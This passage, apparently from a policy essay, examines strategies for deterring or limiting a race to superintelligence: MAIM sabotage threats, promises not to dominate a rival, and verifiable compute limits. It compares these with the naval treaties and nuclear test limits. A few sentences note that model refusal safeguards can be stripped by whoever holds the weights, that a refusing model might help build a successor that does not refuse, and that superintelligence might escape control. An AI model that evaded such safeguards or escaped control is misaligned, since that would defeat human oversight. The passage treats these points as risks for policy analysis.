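- Chips, computing power and data centers are visible, but new algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from less data may matter just as much.
- A breakthrough might come too quickly for intelligence agencies to confirm it.
- Research is spread over at least a dozen American laboratories, several allied ones and a group of Chinese companies that are harder to infiltrate.
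- The spying needed to watch a rival can also be used to steal its secrets, so it may provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent.

His best example is R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost much less to develop than leading American models, and senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. The case shows that foreign agencies can miss an important advance, although R1 was not a decisive breakthrough and DeepSeek announced it openly. A government that expected sabotage would be much quieter, and might even spread false reports that its research was going badly.

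Arnold worries most about what each side will do when it knows that neither has clear information. A government that thinks its rival is about to attack may attack first, and the rival can reason the same way. Better intelligence would help if it showed that a project was harmless, but an ambiguous report could increase the pressure to attack first.

Delaney tries to estimate the probability that the whole argument holds. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

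Small disagreements over the three estimates change the result a lot. It would be 51 percent if all three were 80 percent, and about 13 percent if all were 50 percent. Delaney treats the three claims as largely independent but admits that they interact, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to hit back hard. His figures are personal judgments, useful mainly for showing that MAIM needs several uncertain things to happen in a row.

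### How exact the trigger has to be

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these complaints apply to any race toward superintelligence. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack with or without MAIM, and that structured threats are better than improvised ones. This is a fair point, but a government that publicly commits itself to sabotage may find it harder to stay calm when the evidence is unclear.

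They say that MAIM does have a red line, the full automation of AI research. They call this an "activity," which makes it sound like an act, but it happens gradually and inside a laboratory. They also say that if it went too fast for anyone to respond, the inspections that MAIM encourages could help states enforce an earlier red line.

Their second point is that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds that NATO has not said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before an ally shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nobody would fire.

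These examples show that vagueness can work, but both involve limits on acts. An attacker knows that it is disabling a power grid, and a pilot knows when he has crossed a border. They are unsure only how severe the act must be to bring a particular response. With a limit on AI capability, a government may not know whether it has exceeded the limit. It could provoke an attack by releasing a somewhat better programming model that its rival judged to be over the limit.

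Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that legal terms such as "reasonable" guide behavior without an exact definition. But a court can settle what such a term means, and both parties have to accept the ruling. The two governments have no such judge. Hendrycks and Khoja would rely on continuing talks to clarify the line, and they agree that a threat against something as undefined as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would not guide anyone.

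If talks fail, they suggest that a state could use early, limited sabotage to show a rival that it had crossed a line. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that MAIM works even when nobody can establish who carried out the sabotage. Anonymous sabotage may well make a project fail, but it can't communicate a limit unless the victim knows that the failure was deliberate, who caused it and what the sabotage was meant to stop.

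Hendrycks and Khoja's strongest point may be that opinion can change. They expect governments to regard a bid for superintelligence as close to an act of war, and to accept sabotage as self-defense, once it is clear what superintelligence could do. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive, and Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act. Schelling's theory allows for such a change in opinion, since a difference in kind depends partly on what people expect. For now, each government can describe its own AI program as ordinary research and its rival's sabotage as aggression.

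### A promise not to use the lead

Patell and Guest instead propose that the United States promise not to "trample" an adversary, their word for threatening its survival. They think the proposal is worth comparing with others but don't claim it is the best. The United States would make the promise for its own benefit, because a preventive war would be very damaging to the country even if it won.

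Trampling is an act, so a promise not to do it would extend limits on acts to the danger they don't otherwise cover. The first difficulty, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that the leader would have to keep its promise after becoming too strong to punish.

They consider several ways to make the promise believable, and the example of the two states illustrates why most of them fail. One is for the leader to make a visible sacrifice in advance as a sign of good faith. A leader that really intended to share would gain 10 by avoiding a war (50 instead of 40), so it would give up as much as 10 to win its rival's trust. A leader that secretly planned to seize everything would get 95 if its rival stayed peaceful, so it would give up as much as 55. The dishonest leader would therefore match any sacrifice the honest one was willing to make.

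A penalty for breaking the promise works better, because only a dishonest leader expects to pay it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise. In the example, seizing the rival's share is worth 45, as much as the leader's own half of the remaining benefits, so the deposit would have to be worth more than that. But a dominant state might find a way to take its deposit back.

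The second difficulty, the type-shift problem, is that a government's intentions can change, perhaps because dominance has come within reach. If each new administration independently had a 90 percent chance of keeping the promise, the promise would have only a 59 percent chance of surviving five of them. A rival that believed the current president might therefore still fear that the promise would eventually be broken.

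Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees," steps that would make trampling impossible. Developers might build AI systems that lacked the necessary abilities or refused to help. The United States could begin by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its models should behave. But nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo many such safeguards. A model that refused to help directly might still help build a successor that didn't refuse, or invent something that soldiers could use without it.

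A rival would have to verify that the known American systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. Both are among the hardest things to check under a capability limit. The most convincing form of the promise is therefore itself a capability limit on American AI, with inspections to verify it.

The promise would also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go. It was built by DeepMind, a British company owned by Google's parent. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, so a pledge by the Pentagon alone would probably not reassure them.

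### Why doubt may help

These obstacles matter less if the rival has doubts about the lead. Patell and Guest list three doubts: whether such a lead is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether the United States would use it to trample anyone. In the commitment example, *q* is the product of the probabilities that each answer is yes. If each were 60 percent, *q* would be just under 22 percent, barely below the level at which a limited war is worth fighting.

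A promise can change only the third probability, the chance of trampling, but that may be enough. If the first two were 80 percent each, the promise would have to convince the rival that the chance of trampling was below about 35 percent. As the table shows, a rival that expected to catch up within three years would be even easier to reassure.

In Perry World House's collection, Sarah Kreps argues that most of the risk comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, because governments are then more likely to miscalculate. Uncertainty can make governments calmer on average and still lead one of them to make a terrible mistake. Suppose the best estimate of *q* is 15 percent, but a poorly informed government could arrive at anything from 5 to 30 percent. A government with an estimate near 30 percent would attack.

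The two views are compatible if the doubts concern different things. A rival that is unsure whether decisive leads are possible has a reason to wait, but one that is unsure whether a particular data center is about to produce such a lead may feel that waiting is too dangerous. Greater openness about current projects would reduce the second kind of doubt, though it could also confirm a rival's fears.

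### How likely a preventive attack is

Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his coauthors at the high end and work by Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND at the low end. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out a framework of conditions that make such an attack more or less likely. They considered wars to secure the advantages of AGI as well as wars to deny them to a rival, so the attacker might also be the leading state. A later RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies a similar framework.

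According to the newsletter Import AI, that study found that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Anyone who advises governments therefore faces an awkward choice, because officials who understand how much AI could change may take its dangers more seriously but may also become readier to attack a rival. A public argument for MAIM could also make governments readier to attack, since each would hear that the other has good reason to strike.

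Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that China or the United States would attack. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not work. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. But the paper also cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to stop a change in the balance of power. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

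History gives some support to both expectations. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The prospect of a hostile nuclear power was evidently not enough to provoke an attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But a rival's superintelligence might threaten to end American power altogether, which China's bomb did not.

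Some recent proposals would reduce the pressure without limiting capability. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI industry more resilient and preparing defenses against a rival's AI-enabled forces, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. This lowers *L* in the example, because a state that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less to lose by waiting. But such defenses might alarm the rival, particularly if they protected data centers that MAIM would leave exposed.

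*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study when the two countries might cooperate. When Root adds dangers that both would share, such as misuse or loss of control, the model allows for cooperation to keep the technology from spreading. A government that thinks a rival's superintelligence would obey orders fears being dominated, and may want to build one first. If it expects superintelligence to escape control, it has nothing to gain from building it first, and a limit on capability would protect the leader as much as the follower.

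## Arms limits on levels and on kinds, and what made them hold

Governments limited the tonnage of battleships and the yield of nuclear tests long before anyone proposed limiting the FLOP used in AI. Some of those limits lasted for years between states that deeply distrusted each other. They are the strongest evidence against the claim that rivals can limit acts more easily than levels, although most of them depended on a signed agreement.

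### Arms levels without a treaty

Schelling's view of levels changed. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) observed that the tacit understandings between Washington and Moscow seemed to concern what they did with their weapons more than what they possessed. For instance, patrolling bombers stayed on their own side of certain lines, and neither country jammed the other's military communications. The only exception he suggested was civil defense, which both governments may have neglected for fear of starting a race to build shelters.

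By 1966 Schelling was more open to limits on levels. In "The Dialogue of Competitive Armament," the last chapter of *Arms and Influence*, he argued that the two superpowers were already adjusting their forces to each other through a "half-conscious, inarticulate dialogue." Neither side could enforce the result, and each could check it only with its own intelligence services. Isegoria's *Don’t speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (2026) reprints long extracts from the chapter.

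This kind of limit doesn't need an obvious line, because one state makes clear how it will answer each addition to its rival's forces, and the rival works out that building more will gain it nothing. Winston Churchill tried this in 1912, when Germany was about to buy a quarter more dreadnoughts (the most powerful battleships of the day) than he had expected. The British cabinet sent a minister to Berlin to say that Britain would keep to its original plan if Germany did, but would otherwise build two ships for every extra German one. If Germany had 10 ships and Britain 16, an eleventh German ship would bring the British total to 18, and the German fleet would fall from 62.5 to 61 percent of the size of the British one. The offer failed and Germany went ahead, though Schelling remarked that nothing was lost by trying.

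His more successful example comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington. After 25 years of intermittent racing, France gave up challenging a British fleet 50 percent larger than its own in the mid-1860s. But Huntington also found that in nine races out of ten the challenger demanded parity or superiority. A limit that preserved the American lead in AI would require China to be an exception and settle for less than parity.

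*Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (Downs and Rocke, 1990) treats tacit bargaining as a third path besides war and negotiation. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (2011), an article first published in 1987, defines it as an attempt to influence a rival's choices through behavior instead of diplomatic exchanges. But rivals misread behavior. Suppose two states each hold back as long as the other does, and each has a 5 percent chance every year of mistaking restraint for a buildup. The chance of ten years without a mistake is only 36 percent, and one mistake can start a round of retaliation. If each state waits for two bad reports in a row before it responds, the chance of ten years without mistaken retaliation rises to 96 percent. But waiting also gives a rival that really is building an extra year's start, which is longer than the seven-month American lead assumed earlier.

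Downs and Rocke consider tacit bargaining especially relevant to maintaining treaties after governments have signed them. The 1974 limit on nuclear tests shows why, because the two sides kept to it for years before it formally took effect.

### Two limits on nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a formal agreement. Schelling, writing during this moratorium, expected a total halt to last longer than a selective one, for the same reason that "no gas" was an easier rule than one allowing some gas. He also thought a total halt was attractive partly because its terms were arbitrary, so neither side had dictated them. Both sides knew exactly where the limit was, but the moratorium lasted less than three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

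In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed them underground, largely because a ban there would have been harder to verify. An explosion in the open air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but the American and Soviet governments could not agree on how many inspections an underground ban would need. Each nuclear power monitored the treaty with its own equipment, and the US National Academies report that other governments seemed satisfied with this.

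Even this limit was not entirely clear, because it also covered underground explosions that spread debris across a border. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, Roland Timerbaev (2007), a Soviet diplomat who helped negotiate the later test treaties, recalls that the two governments made serious claims against each other over such leaks. He does not suggest that the disputes endangered the ban, and a leak from a deep shaft was plainly different from a return to testing in the open air.

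The 1974 treaty limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Soviet agencies had wanted yearly quotas of one or two tests above a megaton, three or four at 500 kilotons, and so on down. The Americans would not discuss quotas, and the Soviet negotiators saw that quotas would need stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept. So the delegations finished the text in about three weeks and left the yield limit blank.

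Accounts differ on how Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev arrived at 150 kilotons. A former American official told Timerbaev that the US military wanted 600, and that Henry Kissinger reduced this to 200 and finally to 150. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports instead that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Kissinger raised it to 150 because the defense secretary insisted. Either way, 150 was not the obvious number that Schelling's theory would predict, but once the leaders could talk, they agreed on it during a single visit.

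| | 1963 treaty | 1974 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What it banned | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons |
| Main evidence of a violation | Radioactive debris | The size of seismic waves |
| Time from signing to entry into force | About two months | More than 16 years |
| Main dispute | Whether underground tests had leaked across borders | Whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit |

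The third row makes the 1963 treaty look a little better than it should, since the three governments had been negotiating a test ban for about five years before they signed it.

### How big was the explosion?

Seismologists can detect a 150-kiloton explosion from anywhere in the world, but estimating its size is harder. They first measure the magnitude *M* of the seismic waves and then solve for the yield *q* in

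*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction.

The constants *A* and *B* came from American explosions in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara, where hot rock absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lies on cold, solid rock, so the same explosion produced larger waves there than in Nevada. The bias correction is supposed to remove this difference. Without it, analysts would have put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965 at 300 kilotons.

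The yield estimates also contained random error. In 1974 American experts thought their estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, concluded that calibration and better methods could reduce the factor to 1.3. The table shows how often a single test would appear to break the limit if all the error were random and followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

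| True yield | Error factor of 2 | Error factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilotons (allowed) | 13% | 0.1% |
| 125 kilotons (allowed) | 30% | 9% |
| 200 kilotons (banned) | 79% | 98% |
| 300 kilotons (banned) | 97.5% | Nearly 100% |

Even the less accurate method was a reasonable deterrent. If a state secretly tested five weapons at 200 kilotons, the chance that all five would appear legal was about 1 in 2,500. A wrong bias correction does far more harm because it shifts every estimate in the same direction.

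The American correction was wrong for years. In 1976 the Air Force unit that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields well over the limit. The following year its scientific panel accepted that the estimates needed correcting, but it chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 until 1990 the US government repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, as did about the same number of American tests when measured in the same way. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) also traced the accusations to the difference in geology.

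The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates with CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the American and Soviet governments tried to settle the matter with one explosion in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan, both measured on site by both sides. After the second, in September 1988, the White House said that CORRTEX had proved effective (Reagan Library, 1988).

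In Nevada, however, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit, according to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine. Nobody seriously thought the United States had cheated, and Soviet seismologists, using the kind of method that American officials called unreliable, put the yield at the planned 140 kilotons.

The two governments then wrote a new verification protocol. According to the Arms Control Association, the protocol provided for on-site yield measurements, seismic monitoring and inspections, and the treaty entered into force on December 11, 1990.

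van der Vink and Paine argue that poor measurement was mostly a pretext. In their account, officials who wanted to keep testing exaggerated the uncertainty and promoted CORRTEX partly because it was useless for monitoring a complete ban. They were hardly neutral, since Paine worked for an environmental group that supported further limits, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study. But the administration did keep repeating its accusations after technical reviews had found no basis for them. Opponents of a numerical limit can use honest uncertainty about a measurement to discredit the limit, and they would have much less to work with if the question were whether someone had set off a bomb in the open air.

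Yet as far as anyone has shown, both countries kept to the limit between 1976 and 1990, a period in which the United States conducted about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. They did so even though the US Senate had not approved the limit and, for most of that time, neither country had inspectors at the other's test site. This record counts against the claim that levels make poor limits.

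The limit held partly because it did little to restrict either side. Both had nearly finished developing their most powerful warheads, and the treaty left them almost two years to test new ones at full yield before it took effect. Small violations also mattered little. The Nixon and Ford administrations reasoned that an occasional test somewhat over 150 kilotons would give no great military advantage, and both sides agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

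The test bans also show that the clearest limit, a ban on all tests, can be the hardest to verify. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismologists could reliably monitor a ban on explosions above 10 kilotons. Below one or two kilotons, a state might muffle an explosion in an underground cavity and pass off the remaining signal as a mining blast. Governments have nevertheless observed a limit of zero fairly well. The last Soviet test was in October 1990, Congress suspended American testing in 1992, and in 2007 Timerbaev wrote that seven nuclear powers were observing a moratorium, although the 1996 treaty banning all tests had not entered into force.

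### Battleships and uranium

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is probably the best case for limits on levels. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty defined displacement as a ship's weight when ready for sea but without fuel, and required each country to report the size of its new ships to the others.

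Nobody inspected the shipyards, but a battleship took years to build and foreign naval officers could watch it being launched. The American delegation also gave the negotiators an obvious starting point by proposing to base the ratios on existing fleets. Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and settled for 60, partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. A limit on an act, building fortifications, therefore helped secure the limit on tonnage levels.

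The limits on capital ships held for about 14 years, but navies looked for ways around them. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit the number of cruisers, so the powers competed to build ships of just that size. Some powers cheated on the weight limit. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936, the British discovered that it was well over 10,000 tons.

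Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, mainly because its naval leaders had come to see the ratio as a humiliation, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan then built two battleships of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns and kept their true size secret. Measurement had never been Japan's objection, so better measurement would not have kept it in the treaty.

Israel's red line on Iranian uranium was a demand backed by a threat, and Israel accepted no matching limit. In September 2012 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it, at the point where Iran would have enough medium-enriched uranium to make one weapon after further enrichment. He named no quantity, but analysts worked out that he meant roughly 240 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to about 20 percent.

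International inspectors were weighing Iran's stock and publishing the result every few months. The stock was about 91 kilograms in August 2012 and about 196 in November 2013. By then Iran had produced more than 400 kilograms, but it had kept the stock down by turning much of the gas into oxide for reactor fuel.

This level seems to have held because both sides could read the same figure. Netanyahu's threat is not the only possible explanation, since Iran also needed the fuel for a research reactor and was moving toward negotiations. While its stock stayed below the line, Iran installed thousands more centrifuges, which shortened the time it would need to make a bomb. This fits Lebovic's complaint that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on a red line.

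An interim agreement eliminated Iran's uranium gas enriched to 20 percent in 2014, and a fuller deal in 2015 set much lower limits. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the limits one after another. By 2022 it had more 20 percent uranium than Netanyahu's line allowed, as well as some enriched to 60 percent. Israel did not bomb the enrichment plants until June 2025. Inspectors had accurately reported that Iran crossed the line, but by then neither side could use it to predict when an attack would come.

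### What a limit on a level needs

These cases suggest that a level can work as a limit only if there is a unit both sides can count, a measurement both accept, and a number both know.

| Limit | Unit | Source of the measurement | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Tons of warships; inches of gun | National declarations and outside observation | Written in the treaty |
| 1974 test treaty | Kilotons | Each side's seismologists, later also on-site equipment | Written in the treaty |
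| Israel's line on Iran | Kilograms of 20 percent uranium | International inspectors | Worked out by analysts from a speech |

AI capability lacks the first two. Compute has a unit, but the same number of FLOPs yields more capability each year, whereas a kiloton was the same amount of explosive power in 1990 as in 1974.

A limit that meets all three conditions can still fail. Japan withdrew from a measurable limit because it thought its share unfair, and Iran crossed one after the bargain it was part of had collapsed. The 1974 treaty survived poor measurement partly because neither side badly wanted to test at 200 kilotons. With AI, a government that expects a decisive lead to follow may see very high value in going slightly over the limit.

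Civilian uses also make limits hard to verify. Both superpowers had used nuclear explosions for engineering projects such as digging canals, and no observer could distinguish these from weapons tests. They therefore needed a companion treaty on peaceful explosions, which Timerbaev says took a year and a half to negotiate, compared with three weeks for the weapons treaty. It let observers attend the larger explosions but gave them no access to the device. AI inspectors would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale, because the training run for a commercial assistant can look like one for a military system. The solution might also be similar, with inspectors who measure how much computing a site does but never see the model's weights.

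### Events that can stand for a level

Rivals who can't measure a capability level may be able to agree on an event that marks it. For example, if every large cluster of chips has to appear on a list, an analyst who finds an unlisted one can identify a violation without estimating how capable its models are.

| Event | Why a rival could recognize it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a declared training run above the limit | The state announces the run itself | Any run that the state hides |
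| Building an undeclared cluster | Power supply, construction and chip purchases leave evidence | Small clusters and work spread over many sites |
| Expelling inspectors | It happens openly on a known day | Cheating while the inspectors are still present |

The first would mainly catch a state that wanted its rival to know about a run. That could still be useful, since a government might announce one to show that it no longer accepted the limit, much as Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty.

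Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow resembles an undeclared AI computing cluster. When the United States, Britain and France revealed the plant in 2009, they accused Iran of building it in secret, so they didn't have to show how much uranium it could enrich. Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare the plant. A rule for AI would have to specify whether a cluster must be declared when construction starts, when the chips arrive or when someone switches them on.

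Expelling inspectors is the clearest of the three events, but it doesn't guarantee a response. North Korea expelled its inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and nobody attacked it in between. Expulsion also comes late, because a government that had prepared in secret might need only a few more weeks by the time it sent the inspectors home.

All three events are acts, so using them would give a capability limit some of the clarity of a limit on an act. The last two also depend on arrangements that rivals could hardly set up without talking to each other. A cluster can be undeclared only if there is a system of declarations, and a state can expel inspectors only after admitting them.

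### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest attempt to turn an AI capability level into something observable. The draft agreement, written at MIRI, would stop dangerous advances in AI while keeping existing safe applications available. It limits the computation used in training, measured in FLOP, and bans training outright above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold. Governments would track AI chips, and any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

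At the rate assumed earlier for a chip, 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a hidden cluster small enough to escape the rule on chips would struggle to break the rule on training. But an outside government would never spot 16 chips by satellite, so the system depends on tracking chips from the factory onward.

Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) takes their draft as its model and explains why the compute limit isn't enough on its own. Research could make each unit of compute go further, and it could produce methods of training across scattered computers that would defeat the monitoring. It would help inspectors that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can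 advance the frontier. But inspectors would have to judge what a researcher is working on, which is much harder than counting chips. The paper deliberately leaves open where to draw the boundary of banned research.

Other proposals would let the limit change over time. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), chips would report their use to an international agency, which could lower the limit on computation as algorithms improved. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested a similar approach to nuclear tests, in which the superpowers would begin with a 10-kiloton limit that they could already verify, build a monitoring network good enough to verify a limit of one or two kilotons, and lower the limit as they gained experience. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise recommends that governments build the means of halting AI development, which it calls an "off switch," before they decide whether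 to use it. Building this capacity first seems the most practical part of MIRI's program. Governments that disagree about superintelligence could still begin to register chips, and they would learn how well the monitoring works while little depended on it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a game-theoretic model to show why a pause in AI would also become harder to keep over time. If the supply of compute continues to grow during the pause, a state that secretly resumes development can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves its rival less time to respond. The 1974 treaty's limit, by contrast, became easier to keep as missiles grew more accurate and the superpowers had less need of large explosions.

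In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months. If both make progress on safety research and can verify each other's, this extends to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions. One possible remedy is MIRI's earlier suggestion of setting the limit at advanced chip manufacturing, which would slow the growth in compute that shortens cooperation. The plants that make such chips are few, very large and known to both governments.
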